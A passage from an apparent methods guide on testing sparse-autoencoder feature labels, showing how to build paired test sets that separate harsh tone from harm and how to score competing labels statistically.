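Suppose two active passages receive ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, while two inactive ones receive 0.7 and 0.2. The active passage has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If a harder inactive passage rated 0.8 replaces the one rated 0.2, the active passage has the higher rating in only two pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.50, the level of guessing, even though the label and the active passages haven't changed.

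AUROC does not solve the problem of separating a tone label from a harm label. If the scorer answers only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so a perfect scorer using the label "harmful" still gets (q + 1 − r)/2. The score also depends on which models write and score the labels. With random comparison text, the 100 most important features of a standard autoencoder for Pythia-1.4B averaged 0.551 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.669 when the two models swapped roles. This difference of 0.118 is about twice the 0.055 gap a tester would be looking for, though it combines the effects of changing the explainer and the scorer.

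McCann points out the related weakness that one label can describe many features. Among 722 hand-labelled features, 82 percent shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". A high detection score for "plural nouns" shows that the label predicts one of these features, but not that it distinguishes that feature from the other 100.

McCann proposes a discrimination score as a remedy. The tester finds the features most often active on the same texts as the feature under test. For each of these neighbours, the tester draws pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature under test and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the tested feature's text higher. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the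 method takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann supports the proposal with a formal argument but did not try it with a scorer.

This could work well if an autoencoder had one feature for harsh tone and another for harm, but a tester can't count on finding such a pair. The texts that activated only the tone feature would include savage reviews, those that activated only the harm feature would include polite phishing emails, and the label "hostile and harmful language" would not fully fit either group.

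### When similar text doesn't help

Comparison text can be much harder than random text and still not separate a tone label from a harm label. For a threat to break someone's arm over a parking space, a search for passages that are similar in meaning but don't activate the feature might return a notice about parking fines, a polite request to move a car and a news report of a fight between two drivers. These passages share the threat's topic, but none is harsh in tone or meant to hurt anyone, so the correct answer for each is no under both labels.

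If every comparison text were like these, r would be 0 and a perfect scorer using the label "harmful" would get (0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.95. It gets 0.945 with random text, so the test intended to be harder would be slightly worse at exposing the wrong label.

A real scorer would probably make more mistakes on these passages. If it wrongly accepts 30 percent of them under either label, both balanced accuracies drop by 0.15 and the gap between them stays the same. A tester who saw only the drop might think the harder text had tested the difference between tone and harm.

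Comparison texts taken from similar features have the same limitation. A neighbour of a harsh-tone feature might be active on calmly worded threats, which would be ideal, or on neutral descriptions of angry people, which would not help. The similarity of the two directions doesn't indicate which, so someone has to read the passages, or have a model classify them, before relying on the test.

A comparison text helps separate the two labels only if they require different answers for it. If the feature responds to tone, harmful but neutral comparison texts can show that the label "harmful" is wrong. With q still at 0.90, making half of the comparison texts harmful lowers that label's score to 0.70, and making all of them harmful lowers it to 0.45. If the feature responds to harm, harsh but harmless texts are needed to show that the label "harsh tone" is wrong. The test needs both kinds because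 the tester doesn't know in advance which label is right.

Better comparison texts also leave q unchanged. If 90 percent of the activating texts are both harsh and harmful, the two labels still agree on those texts, however carefully the tester chooses the inactive passages. The tester must therefore select texts directly for tone and harm, then measure whether the feature is active on them. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separated reasoning from the wording that often accompanies it.

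## Building a test set that varies tone and harm separately

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), from the same team, gives examples of such texts. One feature looked like a reasoning feature because its strongest examples came from step-by-step explanations, such as one about subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. But paraphrases that kept the meaning and changed the words failed to activate it, while descriptions of objects or artwork that used the same technical vocabulary did. The researchers concluded that the feature responds to words rather than to reasoning.

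Testing tone and harm separately requires two kinds of text. A tone-matched distractor is as harsh as the activating texts but harmless, like a savage restaurant review. A harm-matched distractor is as harmful as the activating texts but neutral in tone, like a calm request for help with a theft. To build the test, the tester writes the two labels, collects and checks the texts, measures the feature's activation on each one, and keeps the texts away from the explainer.

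### Writing the two labels

One label should name only tone and the other only harm. For example:

- Tone: "Text that sounds harsh, hostile or contemptuous towards a person or thing"
- Harm: "Text that requests, advises or intends bodily or financial injury to someone"

Both labels are 12 words long and about equally specific. If one were much more detailed, it might score better because of the extra detail. Words such as "abusive", "toxic" and "threatening" don't belong in either label, because they suggest both harsh tone and harm. The harm label excludes hurt feelings, so an insult alone doesn't count as harm. A tester who counts insults as harm needs different texts as well as a different label.

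The tester can't always use the explainer's own label, because it may mix tone and harm. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer may make it more inclined to mention tone. The prompt contains a worked example with three idioms, including "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". The sample reasoning covers both the idioms and the positive sentiment of the texts, and the finished label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Paulo and colleagues didn't test whether the example has this effect, and their main experiments left out the reasoning step.

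The prompt also forbids lists of possible interpretations. If "hostile tone" and "intent to harm" seem equally plausible, the explainer has to pick one or merge them into a label like "hostile threats". Either way, the label doesn't show the uncertainty that the test is meant to resolve.

### Filling the cells

A four-cell test set covers all four combinations, or cells, of two kinds of tone and two kinds of content. A fifth cell is worth adding for texts that discuss a harmful topic in a neutral tone and for a benign purpose, such as the poison-safety leaflet. The table gives one invented text for each cell.

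| Cell | Text | Tone label fits? | Harm label fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and harmful | "My neighbour's stupid, ugly bike is in the damn hallway again. Help me steal it tonight." | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral and harmful (harm-matched distractor) | "My neighbour's small, green bike is in the front hallway again. Help me steal it tonight." | No | Yes |
| Harsh and harmless (tone-matched distractor) | "My neighbour's stupid, ugly bike is in the damn hallway again. Help me repair it tonight." | Yes | No |
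| Neutral and harmless | "My neighbour's small, green bike is in the front hallway again. Help me repair it tonight." | No | No |
| Harmful topic, benign purpose | "My neighbour's small, green bike is in the front hallway again. Help me prevent its theft." | No | No |

Only the two distractors can distinguish between the labels. Texts that are both harsh and harmful are still needed to confirm that the feature is active on the kind of text that suggested both labels. Texts that are neither show whether it is active on almost any text.

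Without the fifth cell, a feature for the topic of theft could be mistaken for a harm feature, because it would be active on both requests to steal the bike and inactive on both requests to repair it, as the harm label predicts. The request to prevent a theft distinguishes the two because it is about theft but has no harmful intent.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label as a claim that a neuron is active on every text that fits the label and on no others. Together, the two distractors test both parts of that claim for each label.

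### Where the texts can come from

Natural text is the most realistic source, and it resembles the text the explainer worked from. A tester could look for harsh but harmless passages in restaurant reviews and product complaints, and for polite but harmful ones in collections of fraudulent emails. But it is hard to find passages that match in everything except tone and harm. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* when they labelled features of image models. They searched for real images that resembled the activating ones but lacked the concept, and got poor results. They took this as a sign that real examples differing in a single concept are rare.

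Some of the examples can come from existing datasets. Implicit hate speech, which attacks a group without openly abusive words, is one candidate for harm in mild language. The Latent Hatred dataset, also known as the Implicit Hate Corpus, contains 21,480 tweets from accounts of known hate groups, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). About 33 percent are implicit hate, 5 percent explicit hate and 62 percent not hateful.

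But some tweets in the implicit category will sound harsh, because it includes threats, incitement to violence and irony. It also includes stereotypes and expressions of white grievance, which may not request or intend the kind of injury the harm label describes. A tester could use only the tweets that pass separate checks for tone and harm.

The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has more useful annotations. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) notes that SBIC records separately whether a post is offensive and whether the writer intended to offend. These are imperfect proxies for harsh tone and intent to injure, but posts where the two annotations disagree are a good place to look for distractors.

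Some versions of SBIC discard this information. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses 44,875 SBIC posts but merges every kind of abuse into a single "hate" label, which covers 23,599 posts. A tester would need the original annotations. A tester would also need the original labels for DynaHate, a set of 41,255 entries that people wrote with a model in the loop to produce difficult cases. About 54 percent of the entries are hateful, and the original labels distinguish threats from other types of hate.

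HateXplain is a possible source of harsh language that is not hateful. *SMARTER* (2025) describes it as 20,148 posts from the social networks Gab and Twitter, which crowdworkers sorted into hate, offensive and normal. The "offensive" posts are the relevant ones here, although many may insult or threaten individuals.

Researchers who test whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests have collected many harmful prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses 200 prompts from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench, 440 from SorryBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. Prompts like these are often plain instructions, so they suit the neutral-tone, harmful-content cell better than hate speech does. A language model can reword them in a wider range of tones, as in *Say It Differently* (2025), which used eleven tones from polite to hostile.

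Other collections contain harmless prompts with alarming words, which researchers use to find chatbots that refuse too much:

- XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones in similar language, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that resemble harmful requests but are benign. According to *RSafe* (2025), it also has a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refuse, and 600 truly toxic prompts for comparison.
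- FakeHarm has 18 types of benign prompt, including definitions, historical discussion and sensitive terms in professional settings. It comes from *Safety for Whom?* (2026).

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) explains that XSTest matches its safe prompts to unsafe ones in wording and topic. Most of these safe prompts aren't tone-matched distractors, though they look similar. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process contains an alarming verb but sounds calm. Such prompts belong in the fifth cell or among the neutral, harmless texts. In the harsh, harmless cell, they would test whether the feature responds to vocabulary, and a tone feature would be inactive on them.

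FakeHarm also applies two filters to its prompts, but only the first suits this test. It removes prompts that WildGuard, a model that detects harmful content, classifies as actually harmful. The second removes prompts that the target model didn't answer helpfully. Those may be the harmless prompts that the model is most likely to misclassify as harmful, so a tester studying the same model would want to keep them.

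None of these collections was designed to include text that is harsh in tone but harmless in purpose. A tester will probably need reviews, complaints and rewritten text to cover that combination.

A rewrite starts with one text and changes only its tone or only its harm. For example, a language model could remove the harmful purpose from the harsh request to steal the bike, which would produce the harsh request to repair it. Rewriting both versions in a neutral tone would complete the set of four, or quartet.

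*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses similar pairs. In one pair, the harmful request is for help embezzling money from an employer without getting caught, and the harmless one is for help handling the employer's money honestly. The requests share a topic and an opening, but "embezzle" appears only in the harmful request and "honestly" only in the harmless one. A feature that responded to the word "embezzle" would therefore separate them as well as a feature that responded to harm.

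Rewritten text has its own faults, so a tester should mix it with natural text in every cell. It also helps to draw the starting texts for the quartets from all four cells. If every quartet began with a real threat, all the harmless texts would be rewrites, and the feature might respond to signs of rewriting instead of the absence of harm.

### Checking tone, harm and everything else

Readers may disagree with a writer who meant a text to be harsh but harmless, so raters should judge every text without knowing its intended tone and harm or whether it activated the feature. They should also rate tone and harm separately, ideally with different people rating each, because someone who has just rated a message as hostile may be more inclined to call it harmful.

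One rater might score how harsh each text sounds from 1 to 5, ignoring what it asks for, while another scores how likely the requested or intended act is to injure someone, ignoring the wording. The tester then needs cutoffs. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) set its cutoff for SBIC at 1, the highest score on that dataset's 0-to-1 offensiveness scale. For a four-cell set, using texts from both ends of the 1-to-5 scale, such as 1 or 2 for neutral and 4 or 5 for harsh, and leaving out the middle is safer.

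At least two people should answer each question, so that the tester can measure how well they agree. The percentage of matching answers can mislead, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. If both call half of the texts harsh and they agree on 90 percent, pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If both call only 10 percent harsh, they would agree by chance on 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so the same 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

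Low agreement can mean that the question is unclear. If raters find harm in savage restaurant reviews, they may be counting damage to the restaurant's business, and the tester has to decide whether the definition includes that. Removing every disputed text produces cleaner cells, but the remaining texts are easier to judge than ordinary ones, so the tester should report how many texts they removed from each cell.

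A language model can do much of this rating cheaply, but it may confuse harsh tone with harm, which is the mistake under investigation. A harm classifier with that fault would reject many of the harsh, harmless texts and keep the mildest-sounding ones. People should check at least a sample from every cell, including texts the model rejected.

The cells also have to match in length, topic and vocabulary. A longer text gives a feature more chances to be active. If a feature is active at random on 1 percent of tokens, it will be active somewhere in about 18 percent of 20-token texts but 33 percent of 40-token texts. All five texts about the bike have 16 words, but the tester should count tokens instead, because the model processes tokens.

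It is easy to match the topic within a quartet but hard to match the vocabulary. In the bicycle example, changing the tone replaces "stupid, ugly" and "damn" with "small, green" and "front", and changing the harm replaces "steal" with "repair". A feature for the word "steal" would therefore look like a harm feature, and one for "stupid" would look like a tone feature.

Balancing the words across the whole set solves this problem. Some harmless texts can use "steal", as in "steal the show", and some harmful ones can avoid alarming verbs, as in "Help me take it before he notices." Harshness should likewise come from sarcasm in some texts and from insults to objects or blunt impatience in others. The tester can then list the words that occur much more often in harmful texts than in harmless ones, or in harsh texts than in neutral ones, and revise the texts that depend on them.

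Fifty texts in each of the five cells would make a set of 250. With 50 texts per cell, the share of a cell's texts on which a feature is active has a standard error of at most 0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish a feature active on 80 percent of a cell from one active on 20 percent, but not 80 percent from 70 percent.

### Measuring the feature

The tester next runs the model on every text and records how strongly the feature is active. This measurement is the correct answer that the scorer has to predict. If the feature is inactive on the calm request to steal a bike, the correct answer is "inactive", even though the request is harmful. If harmfulness were the correct answer instead, the harm label would get a perfect score for every feature, even one that responds to gardening.

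A text that fits a label may still fail to activate the feature, as *SAEExplainer* also found with texts written to fit a label about web development instructions. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), agents propose a label for a feature of Gemma 2 2B, test it against real activations, and report accuracy for each category of test text as well as overall. This breakdown suits a four-cell set because overall accuracy could hide a total failure in one cell.

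Every text should be measured with the same model, layer, surrounding instructions (if any) and amount of preceding text. The amount of context can affect whether a feature activates. When Paulo and colleagues split 10 million tokens into passages of 256 tokens, about 15 percent of the features in one Gemma autoencoder were never active. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5 percent were never active.

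A 16-word request may therefore be too short for some features. If a feature is inactive even on the harsh, harmful texts, the tester can't use the results to choose between the labels and should try placing all of the texts in a longer context. When writing labels, Paulo and colleagues also ignored activations on the special token that begins a Gemma passage, because the autoencoders weren't trained on it.

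Every text that passed the earlier checks has to stay in the set, regardless of how strongly it activates the feature. *Less is Enough* does filter by activation, because its purpose is to produce training data. It has a language model write texts from a feature's description and keeps only those that activate the feature strongly enough. If a tester filtered texts with harmful content and a neutral tone this way, the counterexamples would be removed and all the remaining texts would support the harm label.

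The tester also has to decide when a feature counts as active. Paulo and colleagues count any activation above zero, as do Meissen and colleagues for features from sparse autoencoders. *Less is Enough* compares the strongest activation among a text's tokens with a fixed threshold.

*SAEVerbalizer* uses a relative threshold for a different task, marking the parts of a passage where activation reaches at least 60 percent of that passage's own maximum. This works well for showing an explainer where a feature is most active, but it can't determine whether the feature is active in the passage at all, because any passage with even a trace of activation has a token that meets the threshold.

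The choice of threshold can change which label looks right. For example, a feature's strongest activation might typically be 9 on harsh, harmful texts, 7 on harsh, harmless texts, 1 on neutral, harmful texts and 0 on neutral, harmless texts. With a threshold of 0, the feature is active on all texts that are harsh or harmful, so neither label fits. With a threshold of 2, it is active only on harsh texts, so the tone label is correct.

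A higher threshold removes stray activations, but it can also remove real ones, such as the weak responses to subtler discrimination that Templeton and colleagues found. The strongest activations can also be unrepresentative. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for pale staining in tissue samples that may be most active on empty slides, which are pale only because they contain no tissue.

The tester should use ordinary text to set the threshold before measuring the test texts. One option is the level that 90 percent of the feature's activating texts exceed. It also helps to record the raw strengths and repeat the comparison at a few other thresholds. If the better label changes with the threshold, the tester should describe the strong and weak activations separately rather than choose one label.

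### Keeping the test texts away from the explainer

Counterexamples can improve a label as well as test it, and OpenAI used them this way in 2023. As Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 wrote its first labels from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated each neuron most strongly. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed that these labels were too broad, according to the contributions listed by Bills and colleagues. OpenAI reported that it could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them, and revising the label to fit the results.

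More recent systems repeat this cycle automatically. *SAGE* (2025) starts with several possible labels for a feature. For each one, a language model writes a text that should activate the feature if the label is right, and the system measures whether it does. If the match is partial, the system revises the label and tests it with a new text. In one example, "technical terms" became "technical discussions in formal contexts". *NeuronScope* also uses activations to revise its descriptions of neurons.

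A revised label needs new test texts, because it may fit the old counterexamples without describing the feature any better. For example, an explainer might label a feature "hostile tone", then change the label to "hostile tone, except in restaurant reviews" when it is shown that the feature is inactive on a savage restaurant review. The new label is correct for that review, but if the feature responds to harm rather than tone, the label will wrongly predict that it is active on a savage film review.

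Choosing the best of several revisions also inflates the score. If ten labels are each right on 80 percent of all possible texts, their scores on the same 50 texts will still vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.057. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 0.89, even though that label is no better than the others. This gain of 0.09 is larger than the 0.055 gap calculated earlier between a right and a wrong label.

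A tester can also give the explainer counterexamples from the start. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) did this with image models in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. They describe a neuron that responds to cartons but could be labeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. For each strongly activating image, they found the most similar image that activated the neuron below its average level. They then asked a model to name what was present in the first group and missing from the second. This produced more specific and more accurate labels than using the activating images alone.

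The equivalent for text would be to show an explainer several harsh threats that activate a feature beside harsh reviews that do not. The explainer could then reject "hostile tone" as an explanation. If the contrasting texts were neutral in tone as well as harmless, the explainer could not tell from them whether the feature responds to tone or to harm.

Bouanani and colleagues also subtract the shared content mathematically when choosing among finished labels. They represent each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust it as follows:

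v = φ⁺ − γ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩φ⁻

φ⁺ is the embedding of an activating image, φ⁻ is the embedding of its contrasting image, and ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ measures their similarity. The number γ, from 0 to 1, controls how much of the shared content to remove. They then look for the label whose own embedding is closest to the adjusted ones, averaged over the activating images.

They warn that removing the unwanted content can also remove part of the concept they want to find. The loss is small for cartons and cats if their directions are nearly unrelated, but it could be larger for harm and harsh tone. If the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing all of the tone direction would shorten the harm direction to 0.6 of its original length, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

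Contrasting examples don't always improve labels. Meissen and colleagues compared four ways of choosing inactive images for the explainer, and also tried giving it none. The table shows the resulting labels' F1 scores (in percent) on held-out images, with GPT-4.1 as the explainer. The ranges cover two methods of finding similar images.

| Inactive images given to the explainer | Faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
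|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 58.6–59.7 | 63.4–64.1 | 61.7–61.8 |
| Generated counterparts | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Labels were worse with similar real images than with no inactive images, which conflicts with what Bouanani and colleagues found. The two teams used different images and different measures of quality, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Generated counterparts, which are meant to change only the concept in question, gave the best result for faces, but when Qwen3-VL wrote the labels, they scored 64.7, compared with 66.9 for random images.

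Meissen and colleagues suggest that counterparts work best for something that can be added or removed, such as glasses, and poorly for a property of a whole scene, such as open water. Harm is sometimes easy to remove from a text, for example by replacing "steal" with "repair". Tone usually runs through the whole text, so its counterparts may be harder to write. Their experiments used images, so a tester working with text should compare labels written with and without contrasting examples before relying on them.

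Whichever method the tester uses, the texts for writing, revising and testing labels have to be separate. The tester should split the set by quartet rather than by individual text. If the explainer saw the harsh request to steal the bike and the final test contained the neutral version, the test text would share most of its words with one that had helped shape the label.

Public datasets need the same care, because they overlap. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* combined the four sets of harmful prompts with 500 prompts from OR-Bench, and removing duplicates reduced the total from 1,973 to 1,946. A tester who revised a label with AdvBench and tested it on HarmBench might use some of the same prompts twice without noticing. The tester should also use the final texts only once. If the tester changes either label after seeing the results, the new label must be tested on a different set, because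 the first set influenced the revision.

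## Scoring a tone label against a harm label

Suppose a tester builds a four-cell set with 50 texts per cell and measures one feature on all 200. The results in the table are invented.

| Cell | Active | Inactive | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and harmful | 46 | 4 | 92% |
| Harsh and harmless | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Neutral and harmful | 6 | 44 | 12% |
| Neutral and harmless | 1 | 49 | 2% |
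| All texts | 93 | 107 | 46.5% |

The feature seems to follow tone, since it is active on 86 of the 100 harsh texts and only 7 of the 100 neutral ones. It is also active on slightly more harmful texts than harmless ones. The detection score reflects the large difference in tone but can hide the small difference in harm.

### Detection on the four cells

Given the tone label, a perfect scorer says yes to every harsh text and no to every neutral one. It is therefore right about 46 + 40 = 86 of the 93 active texts and 44 + 49 = 93 of the 107 inactive ones:

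balanced accuracy of the tone label = ½ × (86/93 + 93/107) = ½ × (0.925 + 0.869) = 0.897

Given the harm label, the scorer says yes to every harmful text and no to every harmless one. This is right for 46 + 6 = 52 of the active texts and 10 + 49 = 59 of the inactive ones:

balanced accuracy of the harm label = ½ × (52/93 + 59/107) = ½ × (0.559 + 0.551) = 0.555

The harm label does little better than guessing. The gap between the labels is 0.342, about six times the gap of 0.055 in the earlier example with random comparison text.

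Balanced accuracy is a reasonable formula here because this feature is active on almost half of the test set. It barely penalises overly broad labels for rare features, but in simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, every formula except recall detected overly broad labels when the concept applied to more than 10 percent of inputs.

The tester can calculate these two scores without a language model, because people have already rated every text for tone and harm, and a perfect scorer would give the same ratings. Running a real scorer is still worthwhile because it tests whether someone who reads only the label would apply it the same way.

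### Where the labels disagree

Both labels predict that the feature is active on harsh, harmful texts and inactive on neutral, harmless ones. Each label is correct on 95 of those 100 texts (46 + 49), which raises both scores but doesn't help the tester choose between them.

The tone label and the harm label disagree only on the 100 distractors. The tone label is right on 40 of the 50 harsh, harmless texts and 44 of the 50 neutral, harmful texts, for a total of 84. The harm label is right on the other 16.

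McNemar's test measures whether such a lead could be due to chance. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe it as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data. It uses only the cases where one classifier is right and the other is wrong. If two labels were equally good, each would win about half of these cases. With b wins for one label and c for the other:

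χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (84 − 16)² / (84 + 16) = 46.24

If the two labels were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests and reach 46.24 in fewer than one in ten billion.

This formula is an approximation that needs at least 25 disagreements, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017). With fewer, the tester should calculate the exact probability, treating each disagreement as a coin toss. For example, if one label wins 7 to 1, the formula gives 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.034. The exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.070, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

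Both versions of the test also treat the texts as independent, but the four texts in a quartet share a topic and most of their words. It is safer to count each quartet once. The tone label wins a quartet if it is right about both distractors, loses if it is wrong about both, and otherwise ties. If the 200 texts form 50 quartets, the tone label wins between 34 and 40 of them and loses at most 6, so its lead is still far too large to be due to chance.

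### How many texts a smaller gap needs

A feature that mixes tone and harm will produce a closer result and need more texts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two systems on the same items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the two success rates, and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single item. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80 percent power). With a perfect scorer, exactly one label is right about each distractor, so σ² = 1 − δ².

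| Share of distractors the better label gets right | δ | Distractors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 42 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 80 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 189 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 778 |

A set with 50 texts per cell has 100 distractors, which is enough to detect a 65 to 35 split but not a 60 to 40 split. Similarly, in an example from Card and colleagues where 65 percent of people prefer one of two systems, a sample of 100 people has over 80 percent power, while a sample of 25 has only about 30 percent. Significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the difference.

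A real scorer's mistakes increase the number of texts needed. If the scorer gives the wrong answer on a random 20 percent of texts under each label, independently, the observed gap is 0.6 times as large. For a 60 to 40 split, the tester then needs 363 distractors instead of 189. The tester should still leave the other two cells out of the paired test, because the labels predict the same thing there and any disagreement comes from the scorer's mistakes.

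Testing many features has a similar effect. At the 5 percent level, a tester who compares equally good labels for 100 features will find about five false winners. Dividing the threshold by 100 makes even one false winner unlikely, but with a perfect scorer it raises the number of distractors needed for a 60 to 40 split from 189 to 449.

Scoring both labels on the same texts reduces the number of texts needed. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many items as the formula for separate samples gives. But many sample-size calculators assume separate samples, and a common way of adjusting their results for pairing gives about half the correct number. For two models with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.30 between their successes, the adjustment gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

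### What each activation pattern means

A higher score for the tone label means only that it fits the feature better than the harm label does. The feature may require both harsh tone and harm, respond to either one, or depend on something else. The table gives each possibility in its simplest form, with the balanced accuracy a perfect scorer would get from each label.

| Reading | Harsh, harmful | Harsh, harmless | Neutral, harmful | Neutral, harmless | Tone label | Harm label |
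|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Harm only | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both required | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Either suffices | Active | Active | Active | Inactive | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Neither | Half active | Half active | Half active | Half active | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the feature requires both the tone and the harm, the tone label covers all 50 active texts but correctly excludes only 100 of the 150 inactive ones, so its score is ½ × (1 + 0.667) = 0.833. If either suffices, the tone label covers 100 of the 150 active texts and excludes all 50 inactive ones, which gives the same score. The harm label also scores 0.833 in both cases. The two features behave differently on half of the test set, but a tester who pools the cells into one score per label cannot tell them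 apart. The paired test can't distinguish them either, because the labels tie at 50 to 50 in both cases.

Both labels score 0.50 when neither tone nor harm affects whether the feature is active. They also score 0.50 if the feature is active on every distractor and on no other text, which might mean that the distractors share some accidental sign of rewriting. If the feature is active on every text or on none, balanced accuracy is undefined because there are no inactive texts or no active ones.

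Oikarinen and colleagues connect these patterns to common mistakes in labels. A label is too narrow if it names only one of several concepts that can each activate a unit, and too broad if it names a concept but leaves out the context the unit requires. "Harsh tone" would be too narrow for a feature that also responds to calmly worded harm, and too broad for one that responds to harshness only in harmful texts.

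A label that omits a condition is especially likely to go unnoticed when it is scored on ordinary text, as with the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An informal check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests how common such labels are. Language models turned a sample of labels into text-search patterns, and about half matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

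Real results are less tidy than those in the table, and a pooled score can then suggest the wrong interpretation. Suppose a different feature is active on 46 harsh, harmful texts, 15 harsh, harmless texts, 1 neutral, harmful text and no neutral, harmless texts. The tone label scores 0.851 and the harm label 0.687. The tone label is also correct on 64 of the 100 distractors and the harm label on the other 36, which gives χ² = 7.84 and a p-value of about 0.005. But harsh tone alone usually doesn't activate the feature, which is active on only 30 percent of the harsh, harmless texts, compared with 92 percent of the harsh, harmful ones.

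Adding combined labels helps only a little. For this feature, "harsh and harmful" scores 0.856, almost the same as the tone label. For the original feature, "harsh and harmful" scores 0.729 and "harsh or harmful" scores 0.724, so "harsh tone" is clearly the best of the four. A tester who includes combined labels should write them before seeing any results.

The tester should therefore report the share of active texts in every cell, with its uncertainty. For the original feature, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 81 to 97 percent for harsh, harmful texts; 67 to 89 percent for harsh, harmless texts; 6 to 24 percent for neutral, harmful texts; and 0 to 10 percent for neutral, harmless texts.

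The tester can also use these shares to measure the effects of tone and harm separately. Changing the tone from neutral to harsh raises the share of active texts by 80 percentage points when the content is harmful and 78 when it is harmless. Adding harm raises the share by 12 points in harsh texts and 10 in neutral ones. The average effect of harm is 11 points, with a standard error of about 4 if the texts are independent, so it is probably not due to chance. The feature may respond slightly to harm, or the harmful texts may be a little harsher than the harmless ones. The tester can check whether they are harsher in the raters' scores.

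A two-word label leaves out this kind of detail. Of the 722 hand-labelled features that McCann examined, 70 came with notes, and 39 of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Pipelines that keep only the label lose these qualifications. For the invented feature, the label could be "harsh tone" with the note "active somewhat more often when the text is also harmful".

The fifth cell, which contains examples that discuss a harmful topic for a benign purpose, needs its own line in the results. Both labels predict that the feature is inactive there, so this cell can't show which label is better. It is included to detect features that respond to topic.

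Pooled scores also depend on how many texts the tester puts in each cell. Suppose a feature responds only to tone, and the set has 90 harsh, harmful texts, 90 neutral, harmless ones and 10 of each distractor. The harm label scores 0.90 on this set and 0.50 on a set with equal cells. The share of active texts in each cell would be the same in both sets, apart from chance.

For this reason, the tone label's 0.897 isn't enough to predict how well a monitor built on the feature would work. To predict that, a tester would need the separate shares and how common each kind of text is. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, in the proportions shown in the table, and flags every message that activates the original feature.

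| Kind of message | Messages | Share active | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and harmful | 100 | 92% | 92 |
| Harsh and harmless | 400 | 80% | 320 |
| Neutral and harmful | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| Neutral and harmless | 9,400 | 2% | 188 |

The monitor would flag 612 messages, of which 104, or 17 percent, are harmful. It would miss the other 96 of the 200 harmful messages, nearly all of them neutral in tone. These figures hold only if the real messages resemble the test texts, and the last row is particularly uncertain because its 2 percent comes from a single active text.

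### Marking words in fuzzing

Detection can't use a harsh, harmful text to choose between the labels, because both labels fit it. Fuzzing often can, since the insult and the harmful request are usually in different words. The tester makes two copies of the text and marks an insulting word in one and a word that carries the harm in the other. For example:

- "My neighbour's stupid, ugly bike is in the **damn** hallway again. Help me steal it tonight."
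- "My neighbour's stupid, ugly bike is in the damn hallway again. Help me **steal** it tonight."

The tone label fits the marked word only in the top copy, and the harm label fits it only in the bottom one. The correct answers come from measuring whether the feature is active on "damn" and on "steal". Whoever chooses the words shouldn't know these measurements.

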